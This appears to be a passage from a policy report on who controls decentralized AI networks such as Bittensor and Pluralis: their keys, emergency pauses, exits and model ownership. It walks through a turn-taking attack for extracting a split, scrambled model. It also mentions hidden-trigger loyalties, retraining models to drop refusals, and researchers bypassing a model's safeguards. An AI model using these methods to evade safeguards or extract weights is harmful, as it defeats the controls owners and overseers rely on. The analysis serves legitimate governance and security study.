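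That is a serious problem for Lui and Sun's other proposals, which would tie Bittensor's rewards more closely to trust scores. The strongest version ranks contributors by trust alone. On past data, it raised the correlation between contributors' performance and rewards by 0.36 and almost eliminated the link between rewards and stake. A weaker version, which adds a trust bonus of up to 20%, raised the correlation by only about 0.01. But validators assign the trust scores, and those with more stake have more influence over them. Rewarding trust more heavily could therefore increase the power of the largest validators even as it reduced the advantage of wealthy contributors.

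Networks could prevent splitting by checking people's identities. Two of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined do this. Goldfinch requires identification only from people who want to vote, and 0.43% of its tokens were registered. Nexus Mutual requires it from anyone who wants to hold the token, and 72% were registered. Wide registration is therefore possible with identity checks, but the checks end permissionless membership and let whoever runs them decide who gets a vote.

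Pahari and colleagues prefer a remedy that keeps the existing vote weighting. They would let an exchange divide its votes among its customers in proportion to what each one owns, much as stockbrokers can now pass votes on to their clients. Customers would gain nothing by splitting their holdings, because ten accounts would get the same total as one. This would address the custody problem, but not very large holdings that belong to one person. It also depends on customers voting and on the holders of a network's upgrade keys accepting the result.

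## Who can change, pause or punish within a network

Whoever holds a network's upgrade keys can rewrite the program that counts token votes. Several other powers are also outside the control of token votes: producing blocks, stopping the chain in an emergency, deciding which code users download, and moderating the channels where participants talk. On Bittensor, two closely connected foundations hold most of these powers.

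### The keys to Bittensor

Bittensor's software reserves its most powerful commands for an account called sudo. According to Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a disclosure form on Bittensor that was online in October 2026, any two of the account's three key holders can upgrade or pause the chain without asking token holders. Bittensor calls the three the Triumvirate. They all work for the Opentensor Foundation, which makes them a weak check on it, and the foundation has not published their names.

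A different body, the Rao Foundation, runs the machines that produce blocks. Bittensor uses proof of authority, in which only approved machines may write to the chain. These machines are not the validators who score contributors' work. Whoever runs the block-producing machines can leave out a transaction or stop the chain, but can't spend other people's tokens. Jacob Steeves, who co-founded Bittensor and is known online as Const, is a core developer at the Rao Foundation and the only officer it has disclosed. He also ran the Opentensor Foundation until February 2026.

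| Power | What its holder can do | Who holds it on Bittensor |
|---|---|---|
| Software upgrades | Rewrite any rule, including who may vote | Two of the three Triumvirate members |
| Block production | Omit transactions or stop the chain | The Rao Foundation |
| Emission switch | Cut off a subnet's share of new TAO | Two of the three Triumvirate members |
| Code repositories | Decide which changes reach users' software | The Rao Foundation for the chain, and a separate company for users' tools |
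| Public channels | Restrict what a project's team can do there | Steeves, at least in April 2026 |

Many blockchain projects also have a large founding treasury, and whoever controls it can choose which work to fund. Bittensor has none, because no organization received tokens at its launch. The nearest equivalent is the power to direct emission of new TAO. Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled* describes a switch that is initially off for every new subnet. Anyone can pay to open a subnet, but it gets no new TAO until the Triumvirate turns the switch on. If the Triumvirate later turns it off, participants still receive the subnet's own tokens, but TAO stops flowing into the pool that supports their price.

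The Rao Foundation's *Runtime 431 (proposed)* describes a July 2026 upgrade that needed two approvals. An automated build system gave the first, and the Triumvirate's account had to give the second. Before signing, each Triumvirate member could rebuild the program from the published code and check that it matched the version awaiting approval byte for byte. Outsiders could run the same check, which makes it hard to substitute a tampered file unnoticed, but they could not reject an upgrade they disliked. Bittensor's *Releases* lists eleven network upgrades for July and August 2026.

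### What happened to the Senate

Bittensor's earlier documentation describes another check on the Triumvirate. A proposal also needed a majority of a body called the Senate, so an attacker would have had to compromise a Triumvirate member and control most of the Senate's seats. According to Bittensor's instructions for senators, the Senate had twelve seats, open to accounts with more than 2% of the network's stake.

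The Senate no longer exists. According to a July 2026 copy of Bittensor's *Governance*, developers have removed the Senate's voting command and the code behind it, and "There is no on-chain voting today." Blockworks also found no Senate in the running code, although its list of the project's leaders still includes Senate seats. It isn't clear when the developers removed the code. The instructions for senators were still online in June 2026, so a large staker could easily have believed that the Senate still had a veto after it had been removed.

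Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) describes a new voting system as "live as of June 24th, 2026", but the page was last edited on 19 June, five days before that date. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, describes the same system as not yet deployed, and the list of releases still didn't include it in November. The developers probably prepared the June page for a launch that didn't happen.

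### The planned vote

The new system would add a second stage to every privileged action:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to consider it. Two votes in favor send it forward. Two against, or no decision in time, reject it.
3. At most 32 reviewers then vote. Sixteen seats go to the largest root validators and sixteen to the owners of the highest-priced subnets, with new selections every 60 days.
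4. If 75% of the reviewers approve, the change takes effect at once. If 51% object, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect after a delay of one to two days.

If the percentages apply to all 32 seats, 17 reviewers would have to object within two days to stop a change, and not voting would have the same effect as approving. This would still be an improvement, since two key holders could no longer change the rules over the objections of most of the largest stakers and subnet owners. But reviewers can't initiate any action in that role. Even replacing a Triumvirate member would need two votes from the Triumvirate, so two members could block their own removal.

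The date for giving up the keys has moved several times. Opentensor Foundation (2023) put "Sudo Decentralization" on its roadmap for 2023–2024. In February 2026, Steeves was aiming for fully decentralized governance by the end of that year, according to *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026). In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that on-chain governance would arrive that summer, before the Opentensor Foundation dissolved. By June, the target was around December 2027. These delays aren't evidence of bad faith, since software is often late, but the people who would lose power also decide when to give it up.

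The plan would also replace the Rao Foundation's machines with block producers that stakers choose. In *Are Blockchains Decentralized?*, Sultanik, Remie and colleagues (2022) counted the fewest validators that could together halt blockchains of this general type in August 2021. The number ranged from 2 on Polygon to 25 on Avalanche. On Bittensor it is one, so even two would be an improvement. The change might benefit large custodians, though. According to Gaspar, the exchange Kraken was the second-largest validator on Bittensor's root network in April 2026.

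### Fifteen minutes to stop a chain

On 2 July 2024 a thief began emptying Bittensor wallets and took about 32,000 TAO, then worth some $8 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained*. The developer Manifold explains in its post-mortem, *Bittensor PyPi Hack*, that someone had used leaked credentials in May to upload the altered Bittensor software behind the theft to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python packages. The software sent users' decrypted keys to an address at opentensor.io, which was easy to mistake for the foundation's real site, opentensor.ai.

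The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* gives the foundation's account of that evening. The thefts began at 7:06 p.m. UTC. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26, and at 7:41 it put the block-producing machines behind a firewall so that nobody could connect to the chain, which stopped all transactions. ChainCatcher (2024) reported that on 5 July the foundation was still working to restore normal operation.

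Token holders could not have voted for a pause within fifteen minutes, and without the pause the thief would probably have taken more. The foundation didn't need the sudo keys, because a firewall around the block-producing machines was enough. But the pause also kept every innocent holder from moving their tokens for more than two days. Concentration had also helped make the theft possible, since one set of leaked credentials gave the thief a route to wallets across the network.

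In April 2026 the foundation gave nine code repositories, including Bittensor's Python toolkit and command-line program, to a new entity called Latent 11, according to the infrastructure vendor BlockEden.xyz. BlockEden.xyz argues that this put the network's only client software under one new organization, although the foundation presented the handover as decentralization.

Such a pause stops records and payments, but it doesn't switch off anyone's GPUs. Contributors to a training run like Covenant-72B's would lose their income and the place where they posted the details of their uploads. If they were determined to continue, they could probably find another way to exchange updates.

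### Covenant AI's departure

Late on 9 April 2026 US time (10 April in Europe), Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. The company had trained Covenant-72B and ran the Templar, Basilica and Grail subnets. Its founder, Sam Dare, had worked at the Opentensor Foundation. He wrote that the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "is a lie", as quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), and accused Steeves of punishing Covenant. Steeves answered the next day. The replies below come from The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

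| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply | What chain data can settle |
|---|---|---|
| He suspended emission to Covenant's subnets | He had no ability to do so. He sold some of their tokens, which changed emission as any sale would | The sales, the emission and any use of the sudo account |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power | Nothing, because the channels are on Discord |
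| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure without consulting it | He wasn't sure what this meant | Whether anyone removed a subnet, but not what people announced about it |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Size and timing, if his wallets are known, but not his motive |
| He controls the Triumvirate and deploys changes alone | The Block reported no reply | Which accounts signed, but not who directs the signers |

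The dispute over emission is the easiest to investigate. At the time, subnets' emission depended on flows of TAO, so a sale did reduce it. Gaspar describes the rule as using a moving average of roughly 87 days, so one small sale should have had a small effect spread over a long period. If Covenant's emission dropped to zero right after a small sale, either its subnets were already close to the point where emission stops or someone had intervened.

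The emission switch would have been one way to intervene. It existed by 25 May 2026, when *Restrict sudo_set_subnet_emission_enabled to root origin* (unconst, 2026) proposed that only the Triumvirate should be able to use it. At the time, a subnet's owner could use it too. The July code in Bittensor's *set subnet emission enabled* includes the proposed restriction. These sources don't establish that the switch existed in April. If it did, it should be easy to find out whether anyone used it then, because the software records an event whenever someone changes the setting.

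Steeves may well be right that he couldn't suspend emission personally, since he would have needed two Triumvirate signatures. But that requirement would constrain him much less if two of the three members sign whatever he asks them to. An anonymous site claimed that 38 of the 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure he controlled, according to BSCN (2026). He disputed the site's allegations. Even if the count is correct, it would show who prepared the upgrades but not who approved them.

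In June, Steeves wrote that he and a small group of trusted engineers decide the network's core direction, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*. Bittensor's own documentation, online in April, also described the network as "operationally centralized." These admissions make Dare's general claim about control fairly convincing, but they don't show that Steeves used that control to punish Covenant.

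Dare's own conduct raised doubts about his motives. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that he sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. The owner of another subnet, who goes by Fish, said Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail and given Dare the Templar owner key for free. Fish also put Steeves's sale at about 5% of his holdings, which could be consistent with Steeves's figure because the two percentages are of different totals.

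Gaspar, who works for a crypto trading firm and owns a business that sells data on subnets, wrote that Steeves had "dispelled" many of the allegations, but Steeves had mostly denied them rather than disproved them. Gaspar also mentioned a finding that AI had written Covenant's statement, but this has little bearing on whether the statement was true.

TAO fell about 16% within two hours, from $338 to $285, and later reached about $262. The tokens of Covenant's three subnets fell by as much as 40% almost at once. TAO Daily reported estimates that subnet tokens as a whole lost more than $300 million. Because the accusations and the sale came so close together, the price data can't separate investors' worries about governance from the effect of one very large seller.

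### Pressure from a large holder

A large holder can hurt a subnet without any keys. Suppose a pool contains some TAO and some of a subnet's tokens, and sets its price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant, the simplest rule for an automated pool. If someone sells the pool a quantity of subnet tokens equal to a fraction *q* of what it already holds, then

new price = old price / (1 + *q*)².

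A sale equal to 10% of the pool's tokens lowers the price by about 17%, and one equal to 29% lowers it by 40%. In Gaspar's report, only four subnets had pools deep enough for trades of $1 million or more without moving the price by more than 2%.

Anyone with the same number of tokens could cause the same fall, so removing the sudo keys wouldn't end this power. But a founder's sale probably does more damage than a stranger's because other investors may copy it. Steeves acknowledged that "Visibility is impossible to avoid in my position". His intervention on Discord didn't require tokens or keys. Although he no longer ran the Opentensor Foundation, he could still restrict what another company's founder did in that company's channel.

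Bittensor's leaders also could not easily replace the subnet owner who had left. In TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*, Steeves explains that the network had no way to change a subnet's owner key, so the departed owner kept collecting 18% of emission. His remedy was "conviction", under which people lock up a subnet's tokens to support an owner, and ownership can pass to someone with more support.

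Token holders can now remove a subnet's owner, but Bittensor's Triumvirate determines how hard that is through its upgrades. Bittensor released two changes to the ownership rule in August 2026. The second required a single account to reach an 18% threshold, which made a takeover more expensive than it had been before either change. Anyone who had locked up tokens to defend or capture a subnet had to accept both changes.

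### Networks with binding votes

Akash, which is built with Cosmos software, gives its token holders a more direct say. As Cosmos' *Concepts* explains, any account can submit a proposal with a deposit, and stakers vote on it. If it passes, the chain carries out the proposal's commands automatically, without anyone having to sign afterwards. This works well for changing a setting or spending from a community fund. Upgrading the software is harder because someone has to write the new version and the validators have to install it, and either can delay an upgrade that token holders want.

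NEAR has more steps after a vote. Brooks (2026), in *NEAR Governance Approves 24-Month Path to 1.6% Issuance*, reported in November that the network's voting body, the House of Stake, had approved a cut in the maximum yearly creation of tokens from 2.5% to 1.6%. The decision still needed ratification by a Security Council and adoption by the validators. (The article is marked as "generated by" its author, so it is a fairly weak source.)

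On that account, no single body can change NEAR's rules, but any of the three can block a change. Akash's stakers can decide more by themselves, so the distribution of stake matters more there. Bittensor needs only two signatures, which is faster but gives its stakers weaker formal control over the rules than stakers have on the other two networks, however widely TAO is held.

### When emergency powers are worth having

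Some power to act quickly is hard to avoid. In a study for the US defense research agency DARPA, Sultanik and colleagues explain that users can either accept code that nobody can change and hope its programmers made no mistakes, or allow changes and trust whoever makes them, much as they would trust a central operator. Sultanik and colleagues also found that every widely used blockchain has a privileged group that can change how it works. After a large theft in 2016, Ethereum's developers modified its software to reverse the damage.

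More broadly, Steeves thinks that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions and that decentralizing too early would lock in a mediocre design, according to TAO Daily. He points out that Bitcoin's creator directed it for its first two and a half years. But early Bitcoin miners could refuse to install new versions of the software, whereas one foundation runs all of Bittensor's block-producing machines. Bittensor has also run for about twice as long as Bitcoin had when its creator left.

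He also divides people who respond to his updates into loyal holders who want clearer explanations, skilled builders, and bad actors who use decentralization as a shield, whom he ignores. Some objectors are surely protecting easy money, and paying subnets that produce nothing is wasteful. But if the person in charge also decides who is a bad actor, he can dismiss any critic, and Dare would have been an obvious candidate.

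The 2024 theft justifies a much narrower power than the Triumvirate has. A small group could be allowed to pause the chain for 72 hours but not to change its rules, and a larger body would have to approve any extension. That power would have been enough for the foundation's first response. Setting a subnet's emission can usually wait for a vote.

Bittensor's planned system is not well suited to emergencies. Two Triumvirate members could approve an action quickly, but it would then wait at least a day unless 24 of the 32 reviewers approved it sooner. Once many independent parties produce the blocks, nobody will be able to respond by putting all the block producers behind one firewall. If Bittensor gives up its present controls without adding a limited power to pause, it will be harder to abuse but more vulnerable to theft.

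### Leaving, and copying the code

People who dislike those who control a network can leave, and on an open network they can take a copy of the software with them. Bittensor's license lets anyone reuse its code. In principle this is a strong check on the Triumvirate, because if it behaved badly enough, everyone else could start an identical network without it.

In practice, each contributor has to guess what the others will do. Suppose a fraction *m* of contributors move to the copy, and a fraction *f* of the original network's value moves with them. If each network pays its contributors in proportion to its value, then pay per contributor, relative to the original network before the split, is

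- *f* / *m* on the copy, and
- (1 − *f*) / (1 − *m*) on the original.

Contributors earn more by moving only if the share of value that moves with them, *f*, is greater than the share of contributors who move, *m*. This requires customers and investors to move in greater proportion than contributors. If 30% of contributors move but only 10% of the value does, those who left earn a third of their old pay, while those who stayed earn 29% more than before. Most people will sensibly wait, and the copy may never become established. The original network also keeps the name, the exchange listings and the public channels.

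Covenant's departure shows that a strong team can have the means to leave. It kept its staff and research, and it had millions of dollars from its token sale. Nous Research had previously closed its Bittensor subnet and then raised money elsewhere. But no wider exodus followed Covenant's departure. Several subnet owners declared their loyalty in TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, and Will Squires of Macrocosmos, which runs three subnets, defended Steeves by name. These supporters knew the people involved, but their businesses depended on TAO, so their support is weak evidence that the governance was sound.

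Because Covenant's work was open source, others could copy it after Covenant left Bittensor, and by May they had begun training a model with 1 billion parameters on Templar's old subnet. The model was a small fraction of Covenant-72B's size, but the effort made Covenant's departure less damaging to Bittensor.

The departure put some pressure on Steeves, who proposed a new ownership rule within hours and published his decentralization plan two months later. But the first change to take effect restrains subnet owners, who must now keep tokens locked to be sure of keeping their subnets. By November 2026, no change restraining the Triumvirate had taken effect.

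Exit can be more contentious when the departing party controls a large stock of tokens. Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew from the ASI Alliance in October 2025. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean's side of converting a large reserve of Ocean's tokens into the alliance's currency and selling them, and Ocean denied wrongdoing. The members had merged their currencies but remained separate organizations, so the others couldn't simply vote to keep Ocean in or freeze the tokens. Anyone can use public records to trace conversions and transfers between wallets, but whether Ocean's side was entitled to make them depends on agreements made off the blockchain.

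The ability to leave also limits good uses of emergency powers. If the Triumvirate cut off a subnet for training a dangerous model, its contributors could copy the code and carry on elsewhere. They would need funding, but a single rich backer might be enough.

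## Who holds the finished model

Contributors who leave a network can take its code, but they can use the trained model only if they also have its files. Helping to train the model doesn't guarantee that they do. In runs like Covenant-72B, every contributor trains a full copy and finishes with the whole model. In runs like Pluralis's, each machine holds only a few layers, so its owner finishes with a fragment that is useless on its own.

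After training, the organizers can publish the model's files, let one operator serve the model to customers, or try to keep its parts on separate machines permanently. None of the models trained on these networks is near the frontier, so for now the choice matters mainly as a precedent for stronger models.

### Open weights

Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B under an Apache License, along with checkpoints saved during training and the chat version. The standard Apache License gives everyone a free, permanent and irrevocable right to copy, change and redistribute the work. Anyone who redistributes it must include the license, keep the original notices and mark the files they changed. The license does not restrict what people use the work for.

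Covenant AI therefore can't withdraw permission from a user it disapproves of. Neither can token holders, because the license gives them no role. Even if every holder of TAO voted to stop a particular use of Covenant-72B, the user's copy would keep working. After Covenant left Bittensor, anyone who had downloaded the model could still run it as before.

Covenant would have struggled to keep the base model private, since any contributor could have published their copy. But Covenant made the chat version outside the network, so it could have kept those files to itself.

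More people are allowed to run an open-weight model than have the hardware to do so. At 16 bits per parameter, Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes, which fits easily on an eight-GPU server. A frontier model would probably need more hardware per copy, and the companies with the most chips could run the most copies.

People can also retrain an open model to stop it refusing requests. Long listed this among the uses that could sustain a network while it was still small. His examples included voice cloning, image generators for particular subjects, and small add-ons that alter the "safety profile" a model's designers gave it.

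Sentient, a project that develops open models, adds ownership marks to them. A mark is typically a secret prompt that the model has been trained to answer in an unusual way. An owner who suspects that a company is using the model without permission can send the prompt to the company's service. The expected reply may be useful evidence in a license dispute, but the mark only helps detect use after the fact and doesn't disable the model. The check also requires the owner to be able to query the service, so someone who runs the model privately is unlikely to be detected this way.

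### One operator, and what a token could add

If the organizers keep the model's files and serve it themselves, they decide who can use it and can turn it off. They can easily refuse dangerous requests, but also requests from competitors. A project could still sell tokens in the model, but how much control the tokens gave holders would depend on how holders could enforce the rights attached to them.

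| Right attached to the token | What would enforce it | What the operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the income | A smart contract, if customers pay through it; otherwise a contract with the operator | Sell access privately and keep the money |
| Use of the model | The operator's login system | Close the account or the whole service |
| A vote on permitted uses | A contract or company law | Ignore the vote until a court intervenes |
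| A copy of the files | Possession, once the holder has downloaded them | Run its own copy for any purpose |

A token holder would need a copy of the model's files to run it without the operator. But once many people have copies, none of them can stop the others from running it, as with open weights.

Storing the model on a blockchain wouldn't solve this. Allen and colleagues note that blockchains do not by themselves keep data confidential, so everyone with a copy of the blockchain could read the files. A project could instead encrypt the files and have secure hardware unlock them only after token holders approve. That would give holders a real veto, as long as nobody had kept an unencrypted copy from training. Allen and colleagues found that decentralized governance has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI, so there is little experience to draw on.

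Proponents are often vague about which rights they mean. Pluralis wants models to be "owned by the collective", and its public dashboard gave each contributor to Pluralis-8B a score and a ranking. A project could use such scores to divide income, but on their own they only record work.

### Keeping the parts of a model separate

Open AI today depends on large companies giving away their models' weights, as Pluralis complains in *A Third Path*. A network that trains its own model has to pay for a lot of computing. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, by eight Pluralis researchers, argues that contributors can recover this cost only if customers have to pay the network for access. Customers won't pay if one contributor can take a copy of the whole model. The code and data can be public, but the researchers want the complete weights never to exist in one place. Keeping the weights split up might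 also reconcile Long's promises of public ownership and guaranteed access.

Pluralis splits the layers into stages, but a patient attacker could still collect them all by joining, saving one stage, leaving, and returning under another name for the next. To prevent this, the researchers keep scrambling the stages so that parts saved at different times don't fit together.

Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its result by 3, and the next begins by multiplying what it receives by 4, so together they multiply by 12. The two machines agree on a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its 3 by 2 and the second divides its 4 by 2, which gives 6 and 2, and together these still multiply by 12. Next time they use 5, and the numbers become 30 and 0.4. An attacker who saved the 6 and later obtained the 0.4 has a pair that multiplies by 2.4 instead of 12.

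In a real model the numbers are large matrices. If *V* is the last matrix of one stage and *U* the first of the next, the machines pick a random invertible matrix *T* and replace *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*. The product stays the same because *VTT*⁻¹*U* = *VU*. Honest machines then delete *T*, but an attacker would keep it and could use it to match parts that are one scrambling apart, so the network makes newcomers wait for two scramblings.

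### What the tests found

The researchers ran their tests on single machines with fairly small models. They measured quality partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

- **Running a scrambled model.** After 10,000 scramblings, the perplexity of models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters had changed by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision. At 16 bits, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable, unless the machines kept a more precise copy on disk.
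- **Overhead.** Scrambling every 30 seconds slowed a running model by about 3% and took about 10% more GPU memory.
- **Training.** Three sizes of GPT-2 finished within 0.01 of the loss they reached without scrambling. The researchers used an optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) called Muon, because their method doesn't work with the popular AdamW.
- **Reassembly.** A 1-billion-parameter model pieced together from mismatched parts had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model. Bringing it down to 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch. Bringing it down to 17 took roughly 80%.

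The method therefore makes repairing a stolen set of parts take a lot of compute, at least for small models and ordinary retraining. If the 60% figure held for a model like Covenant-72B, repairing one would take about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That would deter most contributors, but it is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so a frontier company could easily supply it. Customers might also imitate the model by training another one on its answers, which scrambling does not prevent.

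### How many machines an attacker would need

*Unextractable Protocol Models* assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a small share of the machines. An honest majority is nowhere near enough. A network keeps several copies, or replicas, of each stage so that it can survive departures. Suppose it has *S* stages with *R* replicas each, and fills those places at random from a much larger pool. If an attacker owns a fraction *p* of the pool, the chance that they hold at least one replica of every stage at a given moment is

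(1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*)^*S*.

The table uses 16 replicas, about as many as the middle stages of Pluralis-8B had.

| Attacker's share of the machines | Chance of holding all of 7 stages | Chance of holding all of 32 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 600,000 | almost 0% |
| 5% | 1.7% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 82% | 40% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Scrambling offers no protection here, because parts from the same moment fit together. A party that supplied half of the machines would almost certainly hold every part of the model at the same time, and with seven stages, a fifth of the machines would usually be enough. Using more stages makes the model harder to copy. Adding replicas makes the network more reliable but also makes the model easier to copy.

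Shares this large are realistic, since Overclock Labs' contracts may have covered nearly half of Akash's GPUs in mid-2026. A network could limit each supplier to one stage, but enforcing that limit would require identifying who owned each machine.

An attacker with fewer machines has to collect the parts over time. To guard against this, the researchers suggest keeping 3*pR* below about 0.2, which with 16 replicas means a share below 0.42%. Even this limit may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the attacker must collect every stage within three consecutive scramblings. But a stage collected at any time still works if its input arrives in the right scrambled form, so the attacker could insert a correcting matrix between each pair of parts. A machine that stays in one stage receives every *T* for both of its boundaries, so it can calculate those corrections for as long as it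 stays.

On this reasoning, two machines could collect a finished model by taking turns:

1. Machine A gets the first stage, and machine B gets the second while A is still there.
2. A leaves and keeps rejoining under new names until the network gives it the third stage. Meanwhile, B saves every *T*.
3. B leaves and does the same to get the fourth stage, while A saves every *T*, and so on.

With seven stages and random placement, each move would take about seven attempts. The older parts would go out of date during training, but a finished model doesn't change. The researchers propose keeping machines in their assigned stages and favoring the newcomers who have waited longest, which would slow such an attack. Their experiments don't test this, which leaves a gap in the published argument.

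They did consider an attacker who compares the activations that the same text produces at two different times, which can reveal the correction directly. They thought the same text was very unlikely to recur. That assumption is reasonable during training, but a customer of the finished model could keep submitting the same text until it passed through machines the customer runs.

### Who could have copied Pluralis-8B

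Pluralis's own machines together held every part of Pluralis-8B. The company ran eight machines in the first stage, 16 in the last and four in each of the five middle stages, for a total of 44 of the roughly 104 machines when the run was full, or 42%. Avraham and colleagues write of their system that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was probably true of contributors, who could hold only the middle stages, or 20 of the model's 32 layers, but it was not true of Pluralis.

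Pluralis machines also saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps, so the company could have assembled the whole model, whether or not it did. On the project's website, Avraham and colleagues make the weaker claim that no one GPU "has to hold the full model".

The run used AdamW, so it probably didn't use scrambling. A contributor couldn't gradually collect the model, mainly because Pluralis never gave out the first and last stages.

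Pluralis also wrote the software, and its Authorizer checked that contributors ran unmodified copies, so they couldn't add their own rules about what they would run. If Pluralis had issued an update that copied every stage to one server, a contributor's main remedy would have been to leave. Of the 612 clients that tried to join, 208 got in. Most of the rejected requests arrived when the run was already at the 60-contributor limit Pluralis had set.

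Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a newer run, Pluralis-13B, which tested a version in which machines send activations directly to one another instead of through centralized trainers. This removes one central component but doesn't determine who admits machines or keeps the checkpoints.

### Openness and the power to refuse

The table applies the four control questions to each arrangement, assuming a frontier-scale model. Pluralis-8B has its own column because its organizers kept much more control than a network with many independent suppliers would need to.

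| Who alone can… | Open weights | One operator | Pluralis-8B during its run | Scrambled parts, many suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start it? | Anyone with enough chips | The operator | Pluralis | A group that holds every stage |
| Stop it? | Nobody, once copies have spread | The operator | Pluralis | All the holders of any one stage, if nobody else has a copy of it |
| Change the rules? | Each user, for their own copy | The operator | Pluralis | Whoever writes the software and admits machines |
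| Copy and run it? | Anyone with enough chips | The operator | Pluralis | A group that holds every stage |

A split model can give its contributors a much stronger veto than a rental market does. Suppose a model is split into seven stages, each held by 16 machines with separate owners, and each owner independently refuses to run it with probability 0.9. The model can't run if all the holders of any one stage refuse, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.9¹⁶)⁷, or 76%. If each of the 112 machines could run the whole model, all 112 owners would have to refuse to stop it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 130,000.

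If only a tenth of the machines take part, there is a 24% chance that they cover all seven stages and can run the model. An attacker who controls a tenth of the machines therefore has the same chance of holding every stage. A group that can run the model without anyone else's help can also copy it, and others can then no longer stop the group from using it by refusing to take part.

The veto would probably be weaker in practice. On a permissionless network, new machines could replace the ones whose owners refused, as long as someone had saved a copy of the stage. Contributors with a middle stage also see activations instead of text, so they would find it hard to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones and could only refuse to run the model altogether.

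If a model's weights are open, anyone can get a copy and nobody can block a particular use. A project that wants to block some uses has to keep the complete files away from people who might ignore its decisions. Someone then has to decide who may hold parts of the model and whose requests to accept, though the project can share those decisions among many people.

Keeping the weights from everyone also creates a safety problem. *Unextractable Protocol Models* acknowledges that nobody could inspect or disable such a model, which could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown". Outsiders could still test the model by sending it questions, but they might easily miss a hidden loyalty that appears only after a secret phrase. The paper suggests that a diverse group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. To enforce a ban, that group would have to include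 all the holders of at least one stage of the model and be able to keep others from replacing them.

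## Three cases in which one actor tries to take control

Most people who could plausibly misuse very capable AI don't need a decentralized network to do it. A company's leaders have their own machines, and a government can seize a provider's hardware or order the provider to shut down. A wealthy actor might try to take over a decentralized network, but would get much weaker models. The table applies the four control questions to these three cases.

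| Who alone can… | Leaders misuse their company's model | A government cuts off or seizes a provider | A wealthy actor buys into a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a frontier workload? | The leaders | The provider, or the government once it has the machines | Nobody, because the network has too few chips |
| Stop it? | The leaders, or a government or cloud company that finds out | The government | There is none to stop, though the buyer could crowd out smaller jobs |
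| Change the rules? | The leaders, within the law | The government, for any provider it can reach | On Akash, a buyer with enough tokens; on Bittensor, two key holders |
| Copy and run the model? | The leaders | The provider, and the government if it seizes the files | Anyone with enough chips, if the weights are open |

### A company's leaders misuse their own models

Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company and a few engineers secretly use an unreleased model to break into their opponents' computers and plan a seizure of power. They already have the chips and the model's files, so it would make no difference if every provider on Akash refused to work for them and every holder of TAO voted against them.

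The company's other staff, the owner of the data center or the government could stop them, but would first have to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so a cloud company could in principle cut them off. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips and has no outside provider. Cloud companies collect data on how heavily customers use the machines and how much traffic they send, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. This data could reveal that a customer was running a large workload, but probably not that it was planning a coup.

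Networks might still help the victims defend themselves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Defenders with a weaker model could therefore fix some of the flaws that an attacker with a stronger model would look for.

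Anthropic had an interest in showing that the Amazon finding was minor. It also claims that its Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so an attacker with sole access to Mythos 5 would probably find flaws defenders had missed. None of the weaker models Anthropic named came from a decentralized network.

### What the US government ordered in June 2026

The clearest real example of a government cutting off access also involved Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations working on cyberdefense under Project Glasswing.

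| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The law firm called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. The license requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

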